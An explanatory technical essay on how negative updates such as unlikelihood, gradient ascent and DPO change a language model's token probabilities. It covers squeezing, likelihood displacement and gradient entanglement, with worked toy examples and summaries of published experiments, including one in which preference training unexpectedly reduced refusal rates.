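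Gradient descent raises the correct token's logit on both sides of the boundary, and the step is larger above it. The logit of "mug" rises by 1.125 in the last column and by 0.750 with no penalty. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) nevertheless treats the sign change as a flaw. Above the boundary m is negative, so the gradient on the correct token has a size of 1 + |m| p_y, which grows with p_y. The paper argues that training will lower p_y to shrink this gradient, but gradient descent works to reduce the loss, not the size of the gradient. *DisCup* (2022), which applies a similar loss to controllable text generation, derives the same boundary of 0.5 for the other tokens and shows that the correct token's logit rises on both sides of it.

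The boundary is also easier to cross than the figure of 0.5 suggests. Welleck and colleagues penalise every earlier token in the passage except the correct next one, so a single prediction can have hundreds of penalised tokens. Summing their effects gives bystanders a factor of

m = 1 − α Σ_c p_c / (1 − p_c)

where c runs over the penalised tokens. With α = 1, three penalised tokens at 0.26 each are enough to make m negative.

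### Where the two terms balance

Text usually has more than one reasonable continuation, so a trained model should settle on a spread of probabilities. Suppose that the training data visit one context many times and continue it with token i a fraction d_i of the time. Token s has appeared earlier in the passage, so the trainer penalises it whenever it isn't the correct continuation. Averaging the updates over the data and setting the result to zero gives, for unlikelihood,

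p_s = d_s / (1 + α(1 − d_s))

with all the other tokens keeping the relative frequencies they have in the data. This again assumes free logits and a single penalised token.

Suppose the true frequencies are the tea probabilities and "mug" is penalised with α = 1. Training settles with "mug" at 0.143 instead of 0.25, "cup" at 0.686, "pot" at 0.114, "bowl" at 0.046 and "hat" at 0.011. The penalty has made "mug" rarer, as the trainer intended. Each of the other words has become one seventh more likely, so their frequencies relative to each other haven't changed.

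Gradient ascent with the same coefficient has no such balance. The logit of "mug" keeps falling, and "cup" gains on every other word without limit, until the model predicts nothing else. Gradient ascent does reach a balance, and leaves the other words in proportion, as long as α is below d_s / (1 − d_s). This limit is one third for "mug" and about 0.01 for a word that the data use 1% of the time. A trainer who penalises many words of differing frequency can't choose one useful α that is below every limit, whereas unlikelihood reaches a balance at any α.

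This partly explains why unlikelihood training has worked. The balance also leaves each penalised word rarer than it is in real text, which should make held-out text harder to predict, and experiments are consistent with this. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts held-out text. Perplexity rose from 13.2 with ordinary training to 16.1 with token-level unlikelihood at α = 1. In generated continuations, the rate of repeated three-word sequences fell from 42% to 29%, compared with about 4% in human text. Welleck and colleagues saw a smaller rise in perplexity in a model of their own, from 24.6 to 25.6.

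Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) come closest to comparing the two penalties directly in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to repeat itself less, alternating ordinary likelihood updates with a correction. The correction was either unlikelihood on the repeated tokens or a policy-gradient update that scores each continuation by how little it repeats, compared with the batch average. When about half of the updates were corrections, both methods had a perplexity of 19.4, but repetition was 5.6% with unlikelihood and 3.2% with the policy gradient. Combining the two brought repetition below 1%.

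Gradient ascent on the repetitive continuations did no visible harm here, but the set-up was favourable to it. The model generated the continuations by always choosing its most likely token, so the negative updates applied to top-ranked tokens. Every batch also contained positive updates.

### Whether unlikelihood explodes near one

Two papers from 2026 warn of the opposite danger, that unlikelihood becomes violent when the model is confident. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, prepare models for reinforcement learning by raising the likelihood of correct solutions that the model finds surprising and penalising wrong solutions that it finds likely. They use the unlikelihood loss with a coefficient of only 10⁻⁴, and they defend this choice with the gradient on the competitors' logits:

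−p_j · p_s / (1 − p_s)

At p_s = 0.99 the factor p_s / (1 − p_s) is 99, and it goes to infinity as p_s approaches 1. Mu and colleagues conclude that these "exploded gradients" would overwrite what the model has learned or make training diverge if the coefficient were 1.

The formula is right, but the gradient stays bounded because the competitors' probabilities add up to only 1 − p_s, so each p_j shrinks toward zero as p_s approaches one. At p_s = 0.99, the factor of 99 multiplies probabilities that add up to 0.01, so the competitors' gradients add up to 0.99. In general they add up to p_s, and the length of the whole gradient vector is never more than √2. The same bound holds for the ordinary likelihood loss, which Mu and colleagues describe as stable. The loss goes to infinity, but training updates depend on its gradient.

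The factor of 99 still has a meaning. It is the ratio between the weight of unlikelihood, p_s, and the weight with which ordinary training raises the same token, 1 − p_s. Consider a comma that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 and that belongs in correct and incorrect solutions alike. Each correct solution raises its logit by 0.01, and each incorrect one lowers it by 0.99α. If the comma turns up equally often in both, the two forces balance at

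p = 1 / (1 + α)

Training would lower the probability of an appropriate comma to 0.5 with α = 1, but would leave it at 0.9999 with α = 10⁻⁴. This is a good reason for Mu and colleagues to use a small coefficient, though they give a different reason. Gradient ascent is the gentler penalty in this case. For any α below one, the comma's probability keeps rising towards one, because 1 − p scales the positive and negative gradients equally and the positive one is larger.

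Their experiments say little about the explosion. On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% and 26.7% with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴. It scored 26.7% and 15.0% at 3 × 10⁻⁴, and 30.2% and 24.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The largest coefficient did better than the middle one, so chance probably accounts for some of the spread, and all three are thousands of times smaller than the value that is supposed to cause divergence. Without any penalty the model scored 35.0% and 27.1%, so the best setting was about as good as none on this measure. (Mu and colleagues value the penalty mainly for keeping the model's answers varied before reinforcement learning.)

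Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, also write of loss and gradient explosions on confident tokens, but their own appendix derives a gradient on the suppressed token's logit of p_s, which is at most one. The appendix describes the actual hazard better than the main text does. Tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases, and unlikelihood delivers close to its maximum push on every one of them. Their remedy, alongside a gate that selects which tokens to penalise, is to pass the loss through the logistic function, which turns it into 1/(2 − p_s). The weight becomes

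w = p_s(1 − p_s) / (2 − p_s)²

This is about 0.01 at p_s = 0.99 and 0.0025 at p_s = 0.01, and it peaks at 0.125 when p_s = 2/3. Like the plain penalty on p_s, it shrinks toward zero as p_s approaches 0 or 1, and it is smaller everywhere in between. But this shrinking wasn't enough to keep training stable. When Pei and colleagues removed a second term that keeps the model near its starting point, training a 4-billion-parameter model collapsed midway, around step 120.

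An experiment by Welleck and colleagues suggests that a bounded penalty can do harm when it falls on nearly everything the model writes. They let the model write continuations by always choosing its most likely token, then applied the unlikelihood penalty to a random selection of those tokens, alternating with ordinary updates. Penalising 10% of them reduced repeated four-token sequences from 43% to 25% and slightly improved perplexity. Penalising 90% left repetition at 43%, raised perplexity from 24.6 to 26.5, and cut the number of different tokens in the continuations from 10,600 to 5,300.

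### Rounding error near one

Rounding when p_s is near 1 can cause a numerical error that is easy to mistake for an exploding gradient. Much training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a wide range but few significant digits. Just below one, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a probability of 0.99 rounds to 0.988, which makes 1 − p_s 17% too large. Any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly one. Then 1 − p_s is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Software that computes the gradient as 1/(1 − p_s) times p_s(1 − p_s) multiplies infinity by zero and returns an invalid number, even though the true gradient is close to one.

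32-bit numbers push the problem out to probabilities within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one, but don't remove it. Putting a floor under 1 − p_s prevents the invalid number, at the price of a zero gradient for every token beyond the floor. A cleaner method never forms 1 − p_s at all:

log(1 − p_s) = log Σ_{j≠s} exp(z_j) − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Standard routines compute both sums accurately, directly from the logits. Gradient ascent has no equivalent problem near p_s = 0, because log p_s is the logit of s minus the second of these terms.

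In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that common training software rounds the model's outputs to the 16-bit training format by default, before computing the loss. In PPO and related methods, rounding the two log-probabilities biases the probability ratio upwards on average. A penalised token's probability therefore seems to have fallen less than it has, so the limit on its fall takes effect later and training suppresses the token further than the trainer specified. For rewarded tokens, the same bias makes the limit on the rise in probability take effect too early. Both errors tend to reduce entropy, and Petrenko and colleagues recommend keeping the outputs in full precision throughout.

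## How suppression in one context changes others

The calculations so far have treated each context's logits as independent. A real model uses the same weights for every context, so lowering the probability of "hat" after "She poured the tea into a" also changes what the model predicts after "She put on her coat and her".

The size of this side effect is easy to work out if training changes only the matrix W. A negative update in context u then changes the logits in any other context o in the same pattern as in u, multiplied by the ratio

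r = (h_o · h_u) / ‖h_u‖²

where h_o and h_u are the hidden embeddings of the two contexts. Suppressing "hat" with η = 1 lowered its logit by 0.99 in the tea context. If r is 0.3 for the coat context, the logit of "hat" falls by 0.30 there too. Suppose "hat" had a probability of 0.50 after "her coat and her", with the rest on words like "scarf" that the update barely touches. It drops to about 0.43, although it was a perfectly good answer. The logit of "cup" also rises by 0.18 in the coat context, which does nothing visible at first because "cup" is so unlikely there.

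An update from context u doesn't affect the logits in context o only if h_o is at right angles to h_u. In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another, and a model processes far more than d contexts. Razin and colleagues compared different responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated answers, and found that over 99% of the inner products between their hidden embeddings in Llama-3-8B were positive. An update to W from one context therefore usually moves a token's logit in the same direction in other contexts.

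### Three factors in one update

Real training also changes the network that produces h. Ren and Sutherland cover this general case by splitting the effect of one small step into three factors:

Δ log p(· | o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of every token in context o after one training step on context u. The right side is easiest to read from right to left.

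G(u) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. As in the earlier sections, it is p − e_y for a positive update and e_s − p for gradient ascent. The p in this factor causes the squeezing effect.

K(o, u) is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly each logit in context o responds when training pushes each logit in context u. Each entry is the inner product of the gradients of a logit in o and a logit in u with respect to all the model's weights. An entry is large when the two logits depend on the same weights in the same way. When training changes only W, every diagonal entry is h_o · h_u and the rest are zero.

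A(o) turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. It subtracts the average logit change in that context, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change.

Each token in a response has its own context, the prompt plus the response before it, and the effects of all the training tokens add up.

The kernel's effects appear even in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no negative updates. Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with their preferred answers, and tracked the probability of other responses. Rephrased versions of the preferred answers became more likely at first, then less likely as the trained answers took a growing share of the probability. Versions with the words scrambled only became less likely. More surprisingly, when asked one training question, the models became steadily more likely to give the answer to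 another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain one kind of hallucination.

### Whether similarity holds still

The formula covers one step, and K changes as the weights change. To describe a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays roughly stable. This is a weaker assumption than a constant K, which they think may be too strong an assumption for language models.

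They tested the assumption directly on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Using 200 images, 20 of each digit, they computed the kernel repeatedly over 1,000 passes through the training data. The kernel's overall size kept changing considerably, but after the early passes the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly stable: 4 was paired with 9, and 5 with 8.

The same calculation takes too much computation for a language model, because each entry involves gradients over all the weights and every pair of token positions has its own table. Ren and Sutherland instead measured how far the log-probabilities moved and divided by the sizes of A and G. The result is a lower bound on the size of K times the learning rate, and it stayed relatively stable during both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. This evidence is only suggestive, because a lower bound can be loose and a stable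 overall size doesn't show that the individual entries of K stay in proportion.

### When both responses become less likely

DPO trains on two responses at once, so each one's probability depends on both updates. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Write g⁺ for the gradient of log p(y⁺) with respect to the weights and g⁻ for the gradient of log p(y⁻). A DPO step moves the weights by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C combines the learning rate with DPO's own weight on the pair. To first order,

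Δ log p(y⁺) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻)

Δ log p(y⁻) ≈ C(g⁺ · g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The preferred response becomes less likely when the inner product g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². The gap between the two responses still widens by C‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², so the loss falls as intended.

A model with just two weights is enough to show this. Let g⁺ = (1, 0) and C = 0.1, and give g⁻ three different directions, all with the same length:

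| g⁻ | g⁺ · g⁻ | Change in log p(y⁺) | Change in log p(y⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |

In the top row, the step lowers both weights by 0.1, and both responses become less likely when the weights fall. If the responses started with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, they end at about 0.27 and 0.15.

Both responses can become less likely only if the rejected one has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. If g⁺ and g⁻ have the same length, their inner product can't exceed ‖g⁺‖², however closely they align, so the preferred response doesn't become less likely. If the preferred response has the longer gradient, both responses can become more likely, even the one the trainer wanted to suppress.

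Entanglement and the three-factor formula both describe the inner product g⁺ · g⁻. For each pair of tokens, one from each response, the kernel between their contexts is multiplied on each side by the push on the logits. The inner product is the sum of these products over all pairs.

### Why "No" fell along with "Never"

This makes it possible to explain the OLMo-1B experiment, in which training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" nearly eliminated "No". With h fixed, the p terms cancel and the log-probability of the preferred token changes by

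C‖h‖²(1 − p⁺ + p⁻)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. This is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a full run of training in very small steps, and conclude that squeezing can't be the whole cause of likelihood displacement.

Their own theory lets training change h as well as W. They treat the hidden embedding of each context as a set of free parameters, which leaves out the network behind it but keeps the interaction between h and W. The logit of token j then changes by

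Δz_j = C[ ‖h‖²(e_{y⁺} − e_{y⁻})_j + W_j · (W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}) ]

where W_j is the row of W for token j. The ‖h‖² term raises the preferred token and lowers the rejected one. The other term exists because training moves h in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}, and this helps every token whose row points the same way. If the rows for "No" and "Never" are similar, the part they share cancels in the subtraction, and what is left may suit a different token better than it suits "No".

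The following toy model has rows of two numbers each, a starting h of (0, 1) and C = 0.05.

| Token | Row of W | Before | After, with h fixed | After, with h trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 2) | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.838 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | 0.117 | 0.112 | 0.159 |
| Never | (−6, −2) | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

The first number in each row could stand for how affirmative a token is, with "Never" as a stronger "No". The difference between the rows for "No" and "Never" is (4, 4), so training moves h to (0.2, 1.2). Moving away from "Never" means moving towards the affirmative side, where "Yes" is.

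Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one answer over another on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Training Gemma-2B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.65 to a low of 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" were among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. When the two tokens were opposites, the fall could be even larger but did little harm. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, and the lost probability moved to the same word with different capitals or spacing.

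Displacement does not require limited model capacity, multi-token responses, large datasets or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO, all of which earlier work had proposed as causes. It happened in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, and also in models without the earlier fine-tuning. But it does not always happen. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, preferring "Positive" over "Negative" or the reverse depending on the tweet, the correct one-token label became more likely.

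Training on many prompts can make displacement worse. Sometimes this happens because the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. But Razin and colleagues show that training on a pair with different answers can also lower the probability of "No". If training raises "Sure" over "Maybe" on another prompt with a similar embedding, it also raises the logit of "Sure" and lowers that of "Maybe" on this prompt. "No" then loses probability if the model already assigns "Sure" a higher probability than "Maybe" here.

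### Longer responses and the words they share

Most pairs of responses share words. For example, if the preferred answer is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is the same sentence beginning with "Negative", the word "based" gets a positive update after "Positive sentiment" and a negative update after "Negative sentiment".

Suppose "based" has a probability of 0.9 after the preferred opening and 0.7 after the rejected one. The positive update raises its logit by 0.1 and the negative update lowers it by 0.3, because a push on log p is larger when p is smaller. If training changes only W, the two embeddings are equally long and r is the ratio between their contexts, the net change after the preferred opening is proportional to

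0.1 − 0.3r

So "based" becomes less likely once r exceeds one third. Yuan and colleagues derive the case r = 1, assuming that the shared words are at least as likely after the preferred opening. In this case, the word that differs becomes more likely, but each shared word after it becomes less likely. If the shared ending is long enough, these decreases together outweigh the gain.

They tested this by lengthening the sentiment labels with shared endings. The preferred response became less likely with a short ending and even less likely with a long one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. However, the preferred response became less likely even though the inner products in these runs did not meet the condition for that to happen. They suspect that the first-order approximation is too loose.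 The experiment therefore supports the pattern across tokens better than it supports the exact threshold.

Razin and colleagues turn similarity into a score that needs only one forward pass through the model. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

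This has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. The exact theory multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took subsets of 512 pairs around five points from the lowest score to the highest, and ran DPO on each subset separately. In all three models they tried, preferred responses fared worse as the score increased, becoming much less likely in the highest-scoring subsets and more likely in the lowest-scoring ones. Neither edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, nor the similarity of the final embeddings alone predicted displacement.

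The length of the rejected responses complicates this result. Since nearly all the inner products are positive, a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score, and the high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses. A longer rejected response also brings more negative updates, and the ranking test can't separate the effect of these extra updates from the effect of similar content. Razin and colleagues switched to a length-normalised score for their work on refusals.

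### Losing refusals by training on refusals

The clearest case of harm comes from Razin and colleagues, who took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, each model wrote two responses. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

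For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, as with "Never" and "No". Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than mixed pairs, and training on either of those groups alone lowered refusal rates.

When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores, refusals no longer fell. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, refusals fell again. Adding an ordinary likelihood term on the preferred response also prevented the drop, though filtering raised refusal rates further. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from various models caused no displacement, and they note that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, so these results don't mean that DPO generally undermines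 safety.

### When the pushes cancel and when squeezing wins

Similarity between contexts also decides how much squeezing survives when a positive update accompanies the negative one. Suppose again that training changes only W, and that the model makes the same predictions p in the preferred and rejected contexts, whose embeddings are equally long. In the rejected context, the logit of a token i that is neither preferred nor rejected changes by

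C‖h‖²(1 − r) p_i

If the contexts are identical, r is 1 and the squeezing term disappears. A tenth of the term remains when r is 0.9, and four fifths remains when r is 0.2.

Ren gives the example of a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". The updates on "I" cancel completely. At the next position, both responses still share the same context, so the only direct pushes are up on "think" and down on "don't". After that, suppressing each token of the rejected response can squeeze probability towards tokens that are already likely. This squeezing spreads to other contexts through the kernel. Ren expects the spread to depend on how severe the squeezing is, how similar the other context is, and how confident the model already is there.

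Similar contexts therefore cancel squeezing but worsen the other problem by strengthening the negative push on words that both responses share.

### Which account explains what

The squeezing and similarity accounts explain different observations, but they are compatible because squeezing comes from G and similarity from K in the same formula. Ren and Sutherland say that their conclusions mostly agree with Razin and colleagues' and that the differences over squeezing are not a contradiction.

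Similarity explains the "No" and "Never" case better than squeezing, which predicts a rise in "No" when h is fixed. Similarity also explains why some preference pairs do more damage than others. It fits the loss of refusals much better too, because squeezing alone would shift probability toward the most likely continuation, which for most of those prompts was a refusal when training began.

Squeezing explains better than similarity why nearly all the responses that Ren and Sutherland tracked during DPO became less likely together, while text made of the model's top-ranked tokens became more likely. They argue that similarity to the rejected response is too weak to cause such a broad and rapid fall, because the kernel reduces the update's effect on other text. In ordinary fine-tuning with a similar learning rate, the effects on other responses were much milder. The similarity theory is little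 help in predicting where the probability goes in long responses, because the signs of the coefficients in the formula that Razin and colleagues derive for it are hard to predict.

The accounts also have different implications for which rejected responses to train on. Choosing responses that are already likely under the model should limit squeezing, while choosing ones that differ from the preferred response should limit displacement through similarity. In the refusal experiment, the rejected responses were likely under the model because it had written both responses in each pair, but most pairs consisted of two refusals and were therefore similar.

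## What happens to probabilities during preference training

If squeezing matters in practice, DPO should make a model's top-ranked tokens more likely and nearly everything else less likely. Ren and Sutherland tested this with the 5,000 training examples from their fine-tuning experiments, this time using both the preferred and the rejected responses. They trained models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on examples from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

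Tracking every possible response is impossible, so the researchers chose 500 of the training prompts and tracked 14 kinds of response to each. These included the preferred and rejected responses and three rewritten versions of each. The model wrote one version and ChatGPT wrote the other two, one with the same meaning in a different format and one with the same format but a different meaning. Most of the remaining kinds were unrelated to the prompt, such as answers to other prompts, random English sentences and scrambled words.

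### Nearly every response becomes less likely

During DPO, the probability of the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rewordings, then rewordings of the preferred response, and finally the preferred response itself. Ren and Sutherland did not train on any of the rewordings, so this order suggests that the updates spread to similar text, as the kernel in the previous section predicts. Similarity to the preferred response slowed the fall but did not prevent it. The probability of the preferred response typically rose at first and then fell.

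Other groups have found the same pattern. They often plot DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the frozen reference model. In *ACPO* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, the preferred response's reward under standard DPO rises briefly, then drops markedly after step 1,000. A modified loss kept that reward high, but the gap between preferred and rejected rewards ended at about 27 with either loss, so the drop could not be detected from the gap alone.

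Once the probability of a preferred response starts to fall, it tends to keep falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracks individual preferred responses over four epochs (passes over the training data). Of the responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

Adding a likelihood term on the preferred response can keep that response's probability from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds such a term to a length-normalised version of DPO. The preferred response's reward then stays between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected response's reward falls to −14.2. The paper describes this result as consistent with squeezing, but states that it assumes, and does not prove, that squeezing also occurs in responses of many tokens.

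### The tokens that gain

To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland measured what they call the greedy response. At each position, they gave the model the prompt and the preferred response up to that point, took the probability of the model's top-ranked token, and added up the logarithms. The sum measures how strongly the model favours its top-ranked token at each step. It is not the probability of any text the model would write, because each step continues from the preferred response rather than from the model's top-ranked tokens.

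This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For a response of 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top-ranked token would rise from about 0.32 to 0.53. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the preferred responses it trained on by less, from −130 to −90. For Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, Mouiche and Bahi report that the log-probability of the top-ranked tokens rose by only 5.85, while that of the preferred response fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected response by 26.35.

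The preferred response's sum and the greedy sum contain the same term wherever the response's next token is already the model's first choice. The preferred response's sum can therefore fall while the greedy sum rises only because of positions where the response's token is not the model's first choice, as squeezing predicts.

The evidence is indirect because Ren and Sutherland measured the greedy tokens along the preferred response, whereas DPO's negative updates apply along the rejected one. After the first word where the two responses differ, squeezing can affect the measured positions only through shared weights. Ordinary fine-tuning also raises the greedy sum, though more slowly, so negative updates may not account for the whole rise.

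### Why more fine-tuning makes the fall steeper

DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary likelihood training on example answers. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the supervised stage, the faster the probabilities of the tracked responses fell once DPO began.

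Their explanation combines two conditions from the softmax calculation, and more fine-tuning contributes to both. It concentrates more of the probability on the top token, and it eventually makes the rejected response less likely, as it does rephrased answers. DPO therefore starts by suppressing tokens that are already unlikely, in contexts where one other token dominates.

Longer fine-tuning is correlated with a faster fall during preference training, but it also changes much else about a model, including its features. The comparison therefore cannot show that the low probability of the rejected responses caused the faster fall.

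### Making rejected responses likely first

Ren and Sutherland therefore changed the probability of the rejected responses before DPO. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on the preferred responses, as usual, and another on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran identical DPO on each. In the second copy, the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO started to suppress them.

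The probabilities changed as the theory predicts. In the copy trained on both kinds of response, the probabilities of the tracked responses fell more slowly during DPO than in the ordinary copy. The greedy log-probability dropped at the start of DPO, because the suppressed tokens were now often ranked highest, and it ended lower than in the ordinary copy.

To test whether the answers had improved, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku chose between the two copies' responses to 1,000 held-out questions from Anthropic-HH. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the copy trained on both kinds of response.

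| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.543 |

This copy was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on rejected answers, but better at every stage afterward. With about 1,000 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about 0.03 in either direction, so the win rate with Claude as judge is close to a tie after two epochs, but the results after four epochs are well outside that range. Ren and Sutherland left degenerate responses out of the comparison. The copy trained on both produced them less often, so the table may understate its advantage.

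This is the best evidence that squeezing harms the quality of a model's answers as well as its probabilities. But it comes from one small model, and the two judges, both language models, disagreed about the size of the effect. The copy trained on both preferred and rejected responses also saw twice as many examples in the supervised stage, and its DPO stage used a different reference model. Either difference could also explain the result, and a control trained on extra preferred responses instead of the rejected ones would have separated these explanations.

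After four epochs, the copy trained with ordinary DPO beat its starting point in 67% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 64% of those judged by Claude, despite squeezing. A model can therefore produce better answers overall while the probability of the preferred responses in its training data falls.

### Three properties of DPO

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains the fall through three properties of DPO instead of squeezing: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into only suppressing that response, and probability disperses onto responses outside the training data.

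Their argument starts from the derivatives of DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the two whole responses. Writing these as P⁺ and P⁻, they find that

(∂L/∂P⁻) / (∂L/∂P⁺) = −P⁺ / P⁻

If the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected response is 100 times as large. When β is below one and the rejected response's probability, P⁻, approaches zero, that derivative goes to infinity while the one for the preferred response goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO loses its ability to raise the preferred response's probability.

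This calculation greatly exaggerates the imbalance. Training changes logits, and when a response is very unlikely, even a large change in its logits barely moves its probability. The derivatives with respect to log P⁺ and log P⁻ show no imbalance, because DPO multiplies both by the same shrinking weight.

A smaller imbalance remains at the token level, where the push on a logit is proportional to 1 − p. If a preferred token has a probability of 0.9 and a rejected one has 0.0001, the values of 1 − p are 0.1 and 0.9999, so the push on the rejected token is about ten times larger. The formula for whole responses would give a ratio of 9,000. Yan and colleagues show in an appendix that token-level gradients have the same scale for both responses, but argue that the three properties still affect training through the way tokens combine into a response.

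The same choice of variable weakens their comparison with reward models. They argue that reward-model training avoids the three properties because its gradients on the two scores are always equal and opposite, but DPO's gradients on its implicit rewards are also equal and opposite. A more relevant difference is that a reward model's scores don't have to sum to one, so lowering one score doesn't automatically raise another.

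Their simulation shows the pattern more convincingly than the derivatives do. A small network assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four responses are the right answers, which the preference data marks as preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. The first eight start at 0.12 each, and the two unseen responses start at about 0.02 each. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred responses rise, then fall as those of the rejected responses approach zero, and the probabilities of the unseen responses increase.

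The unseen responses must have gained probability through changes to the features and weights that the network shares across prompts, so the simulation more closely resembles the "No" and "Never" experiment of Razin and colleagues. Squeezing can't explain the gain because both responses in a pair belong to the same softmax. With fixed features, the squeezing terms would cancel, as in the case Ren works through, and the unseen responses would lose probability.

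### Testing the source of the responses

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the harm depends on how likely the responses are at the start. In the simulation, the harm was mild when both responses began at a probability of 0.12 and worse when they began at 0.02. They then trained Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters on mathematics problems, taking the preferred and rejected solutions from different sources. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

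| Preferred solutions | Rejected solutions | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| The dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| The dataset | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the 13B model, the source of the rejected solutions mattered most. Using rejected solutions from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model from another family, lowered the score by 6 to 9 points and left the model worse than before DPO. Changing the source of the preferred solutions lowered the score by 1 to 4 points. This fits the squeezing account, in which the damage comes from suppressing unlikely text.

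The 33B results do not follow the same pattern. When the preferred solutions came from the dataset, switching to rejected solutions from Qwen raised the score by 2.4 points. The sources differ in quality and style as well as in probability. The solutions from the 33B model were not strictly on-policy for the 13B model, although Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write similar text because they share training data. Still, the probability of the rejected solutions fell most slowly when both solutions came from Baichuan2-33B, and this setup had the best scores at both model sizes.

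Slowing the suppression further helps only up to a point. Yan and colleagues lowered β for the rejected response while keeping it at 0.1 for the preferred one. On a poetry-writing task, performance stopped improving consistently once the rejected response's β fell below about 0.08. They suggest that training then behaves too much like supervised fine-tuning, so some suppression of the rejected response seems to be useful.

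### Dispersion and squeezing

Yan and colleagues describe the lost probability as dispersing randomly among unseen responses, whereas Ren and Sutherland describe it as concentrating on the top-ranked tokens. Both descriptions can hold because Yan and colleagues consider whole responses, while Ren and Sutherland apply their squeezing calculation to tokens within one context.

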